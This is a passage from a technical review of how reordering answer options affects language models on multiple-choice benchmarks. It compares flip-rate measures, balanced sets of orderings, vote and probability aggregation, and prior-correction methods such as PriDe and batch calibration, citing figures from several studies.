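The near-zero bias, δ, does not rule out a preference for a letter either. Each question has its own random orderings, so the third ordering may put the correct answer at A for one question and at D for another. A model that always answered A could therefore still have a δ near zero. Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge that δ does not refer to positions in the list. The evidence about random variation comes from the repeated prompts, not from this statistical model.

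### When moving the options changes the question

Suppose a question lists mercury, lead, "both A and B" and "neither", and the correct answer is "both A and B". After one rotation, the order is "neither", mercury, lead, "both A and B", and the last option now refers to "neither" and mercury. No option is correct any more, but an answer key that still lists "both A and B" as correct would count the last one as right.

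Hanna and Feng found options of the "all of the above" type in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU questions (6.8%) and kept those questions in the rotations. Even if a model's answer changed on all of them, they would explain only part of the flip rates in the table above. But they could explain every flip by a steadier model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, since 6.8% is almost twice its flip rate.

Questions about images can have the same problem. Paruchuri and colleagues removed questions if they or their options referred to an image by its position. This eliminated 52 of the 70 questions in the Mantis-Eval dataset, but only 5 of the 200 in MedFrameQA. Without this check, a flip rate for Mantis-Eval would have been based largely on questions that reordering had altered.

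Numerical options keep their meaning when they move, but shuffling them breaks up their numerical order. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may make questions harder for models, as exam researchers warn it can for weaker students. A drop in accuracy would then be a real effect of order, but not a sign that the model favors a particular answer letter.

They did not test this explanation. One test would be to compare a random shuffle with a full reversal, since 40, 30, 20, 10 is as orderly as 10, 20, 30, 40. A rotated list such as 40, 10, 20, 30 falls in between, because it breaks the sequence in only one place.

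### Difficulty, missing answers and memorised tests

In a single ordering, the harder questions may happen to have their correct answers at the same letter, which raises RStd without any effect of position. When Hanna and Feng removed position by scoring each option separately, Claude Haiku 4.5 still had an RStd of 3.5 points. Chance alone could produce much of that. With about 285 questions per letter and an accuracy of 86%, random differences between the groups of questions would typically give an RStd of nearly 2 points. Running all the rotations avoids the problem because each question's correct answer then appears once at every letter.

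Missing answers can raise or lower the apparent effect of order. Claude gave no readable letter for 35 of the 1,140 questions with the letter-only prompt. Its accuracy was 84.5% counting these as wrong and 87.2% excluding them. In another of Hanna and Feng's methods, the model wrote out the text of its answer, and a program matched this text to the options. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 59.2% over all questions and 73.3% over the 921 that the program could match.

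The rule for missing answers also affects the flip rate. Hanna and Feng compare only the readable answers to each question, so a question with one readable answer out of four can't count as a flip. Ok and colleagues drop a question unless the model answered it in every ordering, which may leave out the questions that cause the most trouble. Missing answers distort the results most when their frequency depends on the option order. In the Italian reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave four times as many invalid replies when the correct answer came second as when it came first.

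A model may also have seen a published test during training and memorised its answers. Reordering the options makes no difference if the model remembers the text of the correct answer, but lowers its score if it remembers the letter, even if it has no general preference for that letter. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest more broadly that training data may contain too many lists in fixed, conventional orders, but they did not test this.

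Memorised answer letters and a helpful logical order of options should both make a model's score on the original order higher than its average score after the correct answers move. In Zheng and colleagues' placement tests, the two scores were within about a point of each other for all six models, which gives little sign of a large effect. However, those models date from 2023 or earlier, and MMLU has had more opportunity to enter the training data of newer ones.

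### Controls for a reordering test

A researcher can measure random variation by sending each question in its original order as many times as there are reordered versions. Mixing the repeats with the reordered prompts exposes both to similar server conditions. Sending every ordering twice is better, because a model may vary more in some orderings than in others. With four rotations, this takes eight calls per question and gives 4 pairs of calls with the same order and 24 with different orders. Subtracting the same-order pairs' rate of disagreement from the different-order pairs' rate estimates how much disagreement reordering adds.

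Repeating only a sample of the questions saves money but makes the estimate less certain. If 10% of answers change between identical calls, a sample of 100 questions measures that rate to within about 6 percentage points, and a sample of 535 to within about 2.5. The comparison should use the same questions for identical and reordered calls. Randomly resampling those questions, as Ok and colleagues did, shows how much the difference between the two rates could vary by chance.

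The researcher should remove questions that refer to option letters or positions before running any model, so that the results can't influence which ones are removed. A search for phrases like "of the above" will miss some, such as "both A and B", so someone should also read the remaining questions, or at least a sample. Questions with ordered numbers can stay in the test, but the researcher should report their flip rate separately.

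The report should give the number of missing answers in each ordering and calculate the flip rate twice, once counting a missing answer as a change and once comparing only the readable answers. If the two rates differ by more than the order effect under study, the researcher needs a better way to read the model's answers before drawing conclusions about order.

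## How many orderings to run, and how to combine them

Each extra ordering requires running the whole test again, so researchers usually run a few and hope these represent the rest. How many they need depends on whether they want to measure a model's sensitivity to order or improve its answers by combining runs.

### What the orderings cost

| Options | All orderings | Rotations | All orderings ÷ rotations |
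|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 362,880 |

Running the rotations on MMLU takes 56,168 prompts, while running every ordering takes 337,008. A well-funded group could do either. On MMLU-Pro, the rotations take about 114,000 prompts, but running every ordering of the ten-option questions would take about 36 billion.

The length of the replies matters too. Hanna and Feng point out that asking the model for reasoning takes as many requests as asking for a letter, but the model usually writes much more each time.

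### Balanced and unbalanced sets

A set of orderings is balanced if every option appears equally often at every position. With K options, the smallest balanced set has K orderings. Stacked as rows, they form a Latin square, a grid in which each option appears once in every row and once in every column. The rotations are one such set. The table shows the rotations and another such set side by side, with the options numbered by their original position.

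| Rotations | Another balanced set |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 4 1 2 3 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 3 4 1 2 | 2 1 4 3 |
| 2 3 4 1 | 3 4 1 2 |

Option 2 comes directly after option 1 in three of the four rotations and never directly before it, while the other set has each of these orders twice. If a model goes wrong only when a tempting wrong answer comes directly before the correct one, the rotations may never reveal the error.

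Random orderings are easier to generate but usually unbalanced. If a researcher draws four of the 24 orderings at random, there is a 29% chance that the correct answer never appears at A. A model's preference for A then helps only the wrong options on that question. These imbalances mostly average out over a large test, but they still affect the results for individual questions.

Random pairs are worse because 14 of the 23 orderings that differ from the original leave at least one of the four options where it was. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They ran ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 tests in every possible ordering, then checked how well the flip rate from a few orderings predicted the flip rate from all of them. R² is the share of the variation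 in the full flip rate, across models and tests, that the flip rate from a few orderings accounts for.

| Orderings used | R² with the full flip rate |
|---|---|
| All K rotations | 0.953 |
| K random orderings | 0.941 |
| Original order and its reversal | 0.829 |
| One random pair | 0.479 |

The random sets did nearly as well as the rotations, but these figures come from a single draw. Goliakova and colleagues drew 100 random sets for most of the tests, and the flip rate varied noticeably from one set of K orderings to the next, with more variation for pairs.

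The average probability a model assigned to the correct answer in the original order predicted its overall sensitivity to reordering with an R² of about 0.89, higher than the R² for the flip rate from two orderings. This works because accurate models flip less. It gives a rough estimate from a single ordering, but it requires the answer key and doesn't identify which questions flip.

### What the rotations miss

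Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks in all 24 orderings. The average flip rate was 37.7% over the rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orderings. Using the rotations alone can only undercount flips, since they are among the 24.

The undercount hardly affects comparisons. Ranking the pairs of model and benchmark by the rotation flip rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by the full flip rate, with a rank correlation of 0.997. But rotations miss a larger share of the flips in pairs where flips are rare. The average rotation flip rate is 80% of the average full flip rate, a shortfall of 20%. When the shortfall is calculated for each pair and then averaged, it is 26%, because pairs with few flips then count as much as the others.

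For six of the models, Ok and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in some orderings and wrong in others. This inconsistency showed up in the rotations for 76.9% of those questions. For the remaining 23%, the model was either right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation, so its answers looked reliable.

For four options, the rotations are one of twelve balanced sets of four orderings that contain no ordering together with its reversal. The choice among them has little effect on the averages. Over the other eleven sets, the average flip rate was between 37.5% and 38.7%, and the average placement range was between 14.6 and 15.2 points. But the choice does affect which questions flip, and about one in ten of the questions that were stable over the rotations flipped on any given other set.

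These averages give a rough estimate of what a second balanced set would add. About a tenth of the 62.3% of questions that are stable over the rotations, or 6.5% of the test, would flip on the second set. Running eight orderings would therefore reveal flips on about 44% of the questions, or roughly 94% of those that flip anywhere among the 24 orderings.

Rotations are enough to compare models' flip rates, to measure accuracy with the correct answer at each letter, or to check whether a prompt change makes answers steadier. But with four options, all 24 orderings are needed, at least on the questions that pass the rotations, to confirm that a particular answer doesn't depend on order, to select a set of questions unaffected by order, or to find a model's worst case.

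A question with ten options has too many orderings to run them all, so any claim about a single question has to be statistical. If 1% of the orderings would change a model's answer, 300 random orderings have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even if the answer stays the same in all 300, thousands of other orderings may change it.

### Votes, averages and products

To combine the answers from several orderings into one, the researcher first translates each letter back into the option it stood for, because counting letters would only measure the model's preference for certain letters.

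In a majority vote, each ordering counts as one vote for the option the model chose, and the option with the most votes wins. This requires only the letters the model chose, so it works with any commercial service. It also requires a rule for ties. Hanna and Feng break ties with a fixed calculation that uses the question and the tied options but not the letters or the orderings, so that the tie-break can't reintroduce a preference for position.

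A researcher can instead average each option's probability over the orderings and pick the option with the highest average. Zheng and colleagues used this method as their standard for comparison in 2023. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they estimated the probabilities by sampling 100 answers. Guda and colleagues also average probabilities, though they call their method majority voting.

The radiator question shows how voting and averaging differ. The model chose A in all four rotations, so "heat", "electrical", "solar" and "light" each get one vote, and the tie-break decides the answer. Averaging the probabilities gives the right answer, "heat". Over the three rotations in which "heat" was not at A, its average probability was 0.40, compared with 0.23 for "light" and 0.19 for each of the others. In the canonical order, "heat" was at A and had the highest probability, which adds to its lead.

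A third method multiplies each option's probabilities, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. Suppose, as Zheng and colleagues do, that the probability of an option is proportional to a content score c times a letter score p. Over the four rotations each option appears once at every letter, so its product is proportional to

p(A) × p(B) × p(C) × p(D) × c⁴

The letter scores are the same for every option, so only the content score can decide the winner, however strong the letter preference is.

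Averaging each option's probability across orderings doesn't guarantee that the best option ranks first. Suppose four options have content scores of 10, 9, 1 and 9, in that order, and the model puts almost all its probability on positions A and B, without favoring either. In each rotation, the two options in those positions split the probability in proportion to their scores. The best option is paired with a 9 both times and gets 0.53 each time. The second option gets 0.47 against the best one but 0.90 against the weak one, so its average is higher, 0.34 compared with 0.26. Multiplying the probabilities instead can rule out an option because of a single ordering that gives it almost no probability.

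The choice between the three seems to matter little for accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* compares them on two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. None was clearly more accurate than the others over four rotations.

### An ordering and its reversal

Combining orderings by multiplication takes as few as two prompts. Wei and colleagues proposed asking the question in one order and then in reverse, and multiplying the two probabilities of each option. With four options, the option at A moves to D and the option at B moves to C. Each option's product therefore reflects the model's preferences for two mirrored letters, either A and D or B and C.

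Ok and colleagues worked out which preferences this removes. In the table, a preference is the amount added to the logarithm of a letter's probability, so +1 multiplies the letter's odds by about 2.7. The last two columns show the average preference that remains for an option that appears at A and D, and for one that appears at B and C.

| Preference | Added at A, B, C, D | Left at A and D | Left at B and C |
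|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | +3, +1, −1, −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating letters | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | +3, −1, −1, −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Outer letters | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +1 | −1 |

Combining an order with its reverse cancels a bias that rises or falls steadily from A to D, because what an option gains in one order it loses in the other. A preference for the outer letters, A and D, remains in full, because reversing the order moves an option from one to the other. A preference for A alone remains in part.

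To check this, Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences to their models' scores on MMLU. Adding a drift or an alternating preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, but the product did not remove a preference for the outer letters. The models' own preferences are mixtures of these patterns, and few models drift steadily from A to D. With four options, the part that the product does not remove is on average about half as large as the original preference.

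With two options, the original order and its reversal are the only orderings, so the reversal product removes any fixed letter preference. With more than two options, removing that preference completely requires a full balanced set of orderings.

### Is the combined answer free of order effects?

A vote over a fixed set of orderings returns one answer per question, so its flip rate over those orderings must be zero, as Ok and colleagues note. Guda and colleagues report that averaging reduced their permutation bias metric to 0.00 for every model and dataset, which also follows from the procedure. Neither result is evidence that the answer would stay the same with a different set of orderings.

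*Bits or permutations?* reports a fairer test, which averaged the probabilities over the four rotations of the original order, did the same for the reversed order, and compared the two resulting answers. For the smaller model, these answers differed on 19% of the questions, compared with 42% for two single orderings, one from each set. For the larger model, the figures were 15% and 28%. Averaging over rotations therefore removed about half of the disagreement.

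The combining method made some difference. With the smaller model's weights stored at 4-bit precision, which saves memory but damages the model, the two combined answers differed on 33% of the questions after voting, 31% after averaging and 27% after averaging logarithms. Voting probably does worst because it counts a narrow preference as much as a strong one.

### What a vote adds to accuracy

Hanna and Feng compared one request per question with a vote over four rotations of the answer options, on the same 1,140 MMLU questions as before. The vote takes 4,560 requests instead of 1,140.

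| Model | Letter only: one request | Letter only: vote of four | Reasoning: one request | Reasoning: vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.84% | 82.11% | 89.12% | 88.95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.47% | 85.44% | 86.75% | 90.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.30% | 75.18% | 75.26% | 78.42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.12% | 61.93% | 65.61% | 70.70% |

With letter-only prompts, voting over four orderings took 3,420 extra requests. GPT-4.1 mini got three more questions right than in the single run, Llama got 32 more, and Claude got 11 more. Claude's gain may have little to do with order, because it gave no readable letter for 35 questions in the single run, and a vote has an answer whenever at least one of the four replies is readable.

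For every model, one request with reasoning scored higher than a vote over four letter-only requests, though for Qwen the difference was one question. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore do better spending it on longer replies than on more orderings.

Voting raised accuracy more with reasoning prompts, by between 3 and 5 points for three of the models. Replies with reasoning vary more between identical calls, so part of this gain could come from averaging out random variation. A vote over four identical requests would measure that part.

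*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) offers some evidence that reordering helps beyond the benefit of voting alone. On a filtered set of MMLU-Pro questions, reordering raised the accuracy of a vote from 75.4% to 81.6%, while the accuracy of single calls barely changed. The paper's explanation is that reordering makes the same mistake less likely to recur. A repeated mistake can win the vote, but this is less likely when the wrong votes are spread across several options. The filter removed about a third of the candidate questions, so the gain on MMLU-Pro as a whole may differ.

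### How much each extra ordering adds

The second ordering often brings most of the improvement. The table shows the accuracy that *Bits or permutations?* reports after averaging over one, two or four rotations.

| Model | One ordering | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 52.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 35.1% | 40.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 61.8% | 64.8% | 66.8% |

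At normal precision, the second ordering gave the smaller model about two-thirds of its total gain and the larger model more than four-fifths. The exception was the damaged 0.6B model, which answered A on 78% of its prompts and was still gaining accuracy at the fourth ordering. Two rotations put only two of the four options at A, so a strong preference for A keeps distorting the result until all four rotations have been run. A researcher who can run only two orderings should first check how unevenly the model's answers are spread across the letters.

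When questions have many options, even one full set of rotations may take too much compute. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) describes tests that use up to 160 options and combine answers from a sample of orderings. With 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.4%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point over five random samples, so overall accuracy depended little on which orderings were sampled.

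Random orderings have also matched rotations on shorter lists. In a test of models that answer questions about images, *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) reports that averaging logarithms over five random orderings came within 0.8 points of the accuracy from rotations. Balance seems to matter less for overall test accuracy than for the answer to any one question, at least when the model has no strong letter preference.

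### Stopping early

A vote doesn't always need every ordering. With four rotations, three matching answers settle the vote, because the fourth can't change the outcome. With ten rotations, six matching answers are enough. Stopping then saves at most a quarter of the requests on a four-option question and 40% on a ten-option one, without changing any result.

A looser rule is to stop as soon as the first two answers match. With four orderings, this can change the outcome only if the other two would both have given the same different option, making the full vote a tie. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20.3% of the questions with the letter-only prompt, so at least 79.7% would need only two requests, and the average would be no more than 2.4 requests per question. For Llama, which flipped on 54.7%, the average would be at most 3.1. The second balanced set in the earlier table suits this rule because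 its first two orderings are the original and its reversal.

The rule is less safe for averaged probabilities. If the same option leads narrowly in two orderings, a confident answer for a different option in the third can give that option the highest average.

Measuring the flip rate calls for the opposite rule, which is to stop once two answers differ, since further orderings can't change the fact that the question flipped. A question whose answers keep matching has to go through the whole set of orderings. However, stopping at the first flip means not recording the letters the model would choose in the remaining orderings, which are needed to calculate the positional skew.

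### Reusing the start of the prompt

All the orderings of a question begin with the same text. Because of causal attention, the options that follow can't change the values computed for this text. The software can therefore compute these values once, store them in a key-value cache, and process only the option list again for each ordering. Guda and colleagues built an aggregation method on this idea.

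If the shared text has q tokens, the option list has o tokens and there are k orderings, the ordinary method processes k × (q + o) tokens and the cached method q + k × o. The share saved is

(k − 1) × q / [k × (q + o)]

With 60 tokens of question and 40 of options, four orderings take 220 tokens instead of 400 if the software processes the question only once, a saving of 45%. For 24 orderings the saving is 57.5%, and it can never exceed 60%, the question's share of the prompt. Adding a 600-token reading passage before the question raises the saving for four orderings to 71%. If the passage comes after the options, the software has to process it again for each ordering.

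Guda and colleagues tested the method on three models with about 3 billion parameters and four sets of questions. It saved 36–55% of the tokens and 84–95% of the running time. In the paper's discussion, they describe savings of over 90% as token savings, but their table gives these figures for time. The method probably saves a larger share of time than of tokens because it also processes the orderings together as a batch.

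For questions with more than four options, they limited the number of orderings to 24. One of their datasets has eight options per question, which allows 40,320 orderings. Three balanced sets of eight orderings would fit the limit of 24 and put each option at each letter three times.

Caching saves little when the model writes out its reasoning, because each ordering leads to a different reply. If each of the four 100-token prompts above produces a 500-token reply, the cache still saves 180 tokens, but out of 2,400 instead of 400, so the saving falls from 45% to 7.5%.

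## Estimating a model's letter preference and removing it

Averaging over a question's rotations cancels the model's letter preference, but it takes several prompts per question. If the preference is similar across questions, a researcher can measure it on a small sample, ask the remaining questions once each and correct the answers by arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2023 called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It needs no answer key or further training.

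### How rotations reveal the letter prior

PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior for that letter times its belief in the content beside it. For letter i in rotation s,

P(i, s) = p(i) × b(content at i) / Z(s)

Here p is the letter prior, b is the belief in each content, and Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in rotation s add up to 1. The formula assumes that the belief in a content stays the same wherever the content appears, and that the prior for a letter doesn't depend on how the contents are arranged. The prior covers preferences for both letters and places in the list, so the method works without knowing which matters more.

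Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(i, s) = log p(i) + log b(content at i) − log Z(s)

The next step is to average this over all K rotations. Each content appears at letter i exactly once, so the middle term becomes the average log belief over all K contents. This average and the average of log Z(s) are the same for every letter, so any difference between letters comes from log p(i). Exponentiating each letter's average gives the geometric mean of its probabilities, and rescaling these means to add up to 1 gives the letter prior.

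### An example with two options

Suppose a model has a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. On one question, its belief is 0.4 for content X and 0.6 for content Y, so it would pick Y if it had no letter preference. With X at A, multiplying prior by belief gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for X and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for Y. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the first row of the table. With Y at A, the products are 0.42 for Y and 0.12 for X, which give the second row in the same way.

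| Ordering | Probability of A | Probability of B | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at A, Y at B | 0.609 | 0.391 | X |
| Y at A, X at B | 0.778 | 0.222 | Y |

The model answers A in both orders, so the option it chooses changes. A researcher who sees only these four probabilities can recover the prior by taking the geometric mean for each letter across the two orders. The mean is √(0.609 × 0.778) = 0.688 for A and √(0.391 × 0.222) = 0.295 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.7 and 0.3, the values the example started with.

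Dividing the first row by this prior gives 0.609/0.7 = 0.870 for X and 0.391/0.3 = 1.304 for Y. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.4 and 0.6, the model's original belief, so the answer changes from X to Y. The second row also gives 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y, so the corrected answer no longer depends on the order.

### From a sample to the whole test

Finding the prior this way for every question would take as much computation as averaging over the rotations, so PriDe does it only for a random sample, which was 5% of the test in the main results. The researcher averages the sampled questions' priors into one. Each remaining question needs a single prompt in the canonical order, and the researcher divides the model's letter probabilities by the average prior. The sampled questions have already been run in every rotation, so their answers come from averaging the probability of each option's content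 across the rotations.

*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark whose questions can have several correct answers, illustrates the division with four options. The average prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, and on a new question the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Division gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so B overtakes A. (The paper prints 1.0 for C by mistake, which doesn't change the winner.)

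If a is the share of questions in the sample, these take K prompts each and the rest take one, so the average number of prompts per question is

a × K + (1 − a) = 1 + a(K − 1)

With a 5% sample, the method averages 1.15 prompts per question for four options, 1.20 for five and 1.45 for ten. All of MMLU would take about 16,150 prompts, compared with 56,168 for running every rotation of every question.

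The extra computation depends on the sample's share of the test, but the precision of the estimate depends on the number of questions sampled. A 5% sample is about 700 questions for MMLU and about 27 for the 535-question subset that Ok and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated priors stayed stable when the sample ranged from 2% to 20% of the test. A researcher could therefore sample less than 5% of a long test, though it may be safer to sample more of a short one.

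### What PriDe changed in the original tests

Zheng and colleagues applied PriDe to 20 models with a 5% sample and no solved examples in the prompt, and averaged the results over five random samples. On ARC-Challenge, RStd fell by an average of 5.6 points and accuracy rose by 1.3. On CommonsenseQA, RStd fell by 6.9 and accuracy rose by 1.7. On MMLU, accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points. The table shows how much the effect on MMLU varied between models.

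| Model | RStd before | RStd after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 5.5 | 35.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 12.8 | 9.0 | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 12.4 | 1.7 | 51.5% | 51.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 8.5 | 3.6 | 53.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 2.8 | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 5.7 | 64.0% | 64.3% |

Llama-2-70B started with the lowest RStd, and the correction raised it. The same happened to some other models that started low. With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama-2-13B-chat's RStd on CommonsenseQA rose from 3.7 to 6.4. A model with a weak letter preference has little to gain from the correction, and an error in the estimated prior can do more harm than the preference did. RStd in the canonical order also includes differences in difficulty, which correcting for a letter prior can't remove.

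A large fall in RStd doesn't imply a large gain in accuracy. Dividing out the prior changed 11.8% of LLaMA-30B's answers on MMLU. Of these changes, 43% went from one wrong answer to another, 31% from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 0.7 points. The other 0.2 points of the model's improvement in the table came from the sampled questions, which PriDe answers using all the rotations. For Llama-2-7B, which had a much stronger preference, dividing out the prior changed 37% of the answers and added about 4 points.

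Most of the changed answers had a low probability before the correction, and the new answer was usually the model's original second choice. This is because correcting for a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B changes an answer from A to B only if the model favored A by less than 7 to 3, so confident answers stay the same.

### Using the prior on other subjects

Estimating a prior on one test and reusing it on another would save even more computation. Zheng and colleagues tried this with five groups of four-option questions: MMLU's science, social science, humanities and miscellaneous subjects, and ARC-Challenge. They estimated the prior from 5% of one group and applied it to each of the others. This reduced the imbalance between letters, but accuracy fell slightly when the groups were very different, for example when a prior from MMLU's science or humanities questions was applied to ARC-Challenge.

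The prior transferred slightly less well when the prompt contained five solved examples. These examples can change which letters a model favours, as they did for LLaMA-30B, so a prior estimated with one set of examples may be wrong for another. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the subject changes, since this takes little computation compared with running the test.

### Empty inputs and batches of questions

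Two related methods estimate the preference without rotations. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced contextual calibration, mainly for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The answers in these tasks are words rather than letters, but a model can prefer one word to another in the same way. The method replaces the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and keeps the rest of the prompt. An unbiased model should then give each answer a probability of 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

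The correction again divides each label's probability by the model's estimated preference for that label. If GPT-3 gave a real review 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative", the corrected scores would be 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, and the answer would change to "Negative".

Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs, which adds three prompts per test. The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks, but the gain depended on the choice of empty input. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction and ranged from 69.1% to 79.4% with it.

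An empty input can also create a preference that real questions don't produce. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and the model favours "yes". Correcting for this preference cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. With random words from the task in place of "N/A", accuracy still fell to 65.6%. A multiple-choice question with "N/A" beside every letter might mislead in a similar way, because no real question has four identical options.

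Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the preference from the test questions. Their method, batch calibration, averages the model's log score for each answer over a batch of these questions, then subtracts the average from that answer's score on every question. It needs no extra prompts or answer key, and about ten questions were enough for good results. Across 13 classification tasks with one solved example, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

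The three methods remove the influence of content in different ways. The table applies them to a test of 1,000 four-option questions.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra prompts | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% sample | Every rotation of 50 questions | 150 | Sampled questions unlike the rest |
| Contextual calibration | Three empty inputs | 3 | Meaning the model finds in an empty input |
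| Batch calibration | Real questions in one ordering | 0 | Correct answers spread unevenly over the letters |

PriDe cancels the effect of the options' content within each question, while batch calibration relies on that effect averaging out across questions. Suppose 40% of a test's correct answers are at A. A good model with no letter preference will give A more probability than the other letters on average, and batch calibration will correct for this as if it were a bias, moving answers away from A. With only ten questions, the correct answers can easily be this uneven by chance.

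Ok and colleagues tested a variant of batch calibration that avoids this problem by using every rotation of the sampled questions, with the same amount of computation as PriDe. It takes the ordinary average of each letter's probability instead of the geometric mean. In the two-option example, the ordinary average for A is 0.693, close to the true prior of 0.7. This average underestimates the letter preference more when the model is more confident in an answer. If the model's belief were 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y, A's probabilities would be 0.206 and 0.955, and their average would be only 0.58, while the geometric means would still give 0.7.

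In practice the variant did at least as well as PriDe. On tests with three or more options, it lowered the positional skew by about 39%, compared with 32% for PriDe. This may be because a geometric mean depends heavily on very small probabilities, which PriDe's simple product may describe poorly.

Later methods replace the division. CalibraEval uses a small unlabelled sample to learn a function that maps observed probabilities to corrected ones. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* compares its own training method with PriDe and CalibraEval.

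### Scrambling the prior as a control

Dividing by any uneven set of numbers will change some close answers, so a change in the results doesn't prove that the estimated prior is right. The scrambled prior that Ok and colleagues used serves as a control because it assigns the same values to the wrong letters, which makes it exactly as uneven as the estimated one.

They also ran both versions at half strength, dividing by the square root of the prior. The table shows the average changes on the questions not used to estimate the prior.

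| Prior divided out | Positional skew | Flip rate | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, half strength | −27% | −2% | +0.40 |
| Scrambled, half strength | +14% | +3% | −0.17 |
| Real, full strength | −36% | −2% | +0.47 |
| Scrambled, full strength | +34% | +7% | −0.58 |

The real prior raised accuracy at both strengths and the scrambled one lowered it, so the estimate identifies letters the model favours on the rest of the test. The half-strength correction produced most of the gain, which suggests that the exact size of the correction matters less than its direction.

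PriDe also largely removed the artificial letter preferences that Ok and colleagues added to their models' scores, including a preference for the outer letters, which the reversal product does not remove. The variant of batch calibration only partly removed this outer-letter preference.

### One prior for every question

Dividing out the real prior barely changed the flip rate. If PriDe's assumptions held exactly and the researcher removed each question's own prior, the model would give the same answer in every ordering, except for ties. PriDe instead removes an average prior. Estimating a question's own prior requires running all its rotations, and a researcher who has done that can combine the results directly.

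Correcting with an average prior can make an answer depend on option order when it didn't before. Suppose a model has no letter preference on one question and gives X a probability of 0.55 and Y 0.45, so it picks X in both orders. If the average prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, dividing by it when X is at A turns X's 0.55 into 0.79 and Y's 0.45 into 1.5, so the corrected answer is Y. With the order swapped, the corrected answer is X, which means the correction has added a preference for B that the model didn't have on this question.

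Ok and colleagues found that, on tests with at least three options, PriDe stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping but made another 2.7% start. Among questions that had flipped before the correction, the share of answers at the prior's favoured letter fell from 34.9% to 22.8%. PriDe therefore mainly changed which letters the model chose on questions where its answer depended on option order.

In the radiator question, "heat" lost to A in three rotations, by 0.56 to 0.44 twice and by 0.68 to 0.32 once. Restoring "heat" in all three would require an average prior that favours A over B and C by more than about 1.3 to 1, and over D by more than 2.1 to 1.

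Guda and colleagues argue that calibration methods cannot guarantee consistent answers because they apply the same correction in every ordering. On average across their models and datasets, PriDe lowered RStd but raised the permutation bias metric and CKLD. They also write that calibration methods typically need labelled data, but PriDe doesn't.

Some newer methods vary the correction from question to question. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) study models that answer questions about images. They estimate the preference from a mixture of general and question-related prompts, then adjust the size of the correction to the model's confidence. The biases they measured were stronger when the options were more alike, which is a reason to correct easy and hard questions by different amounts.

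*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) applies the same division to a different bias, the tendency to choose well-known names or things. A small program, trained on questions with known answers, predicts the strength of this bias for each question. PriDe can't detect the bias because an option's popularity stays with its content when the options rotate. PriDe therefore counts this bias as part of the model's belief, so a corrected answer may be free of letter preference but still reflect popularity rather than knowledge.

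### When letter probabilities are missing or misleading

Prior correction needs a probability for every letter on every question. If these probabilities aren't available, a researcher has to estimate them from repeated answers. Zheng and colleagues used 100 samples per prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo. At that rate, 1.15 prompts per question means 115 generated answers per question. Small probabilities are also hard to estimate this way. A letter with a true probability of 1% will be missing from about 37% of sets of 100 answers. One zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the researcher has to decide how to treat letters that never appear.

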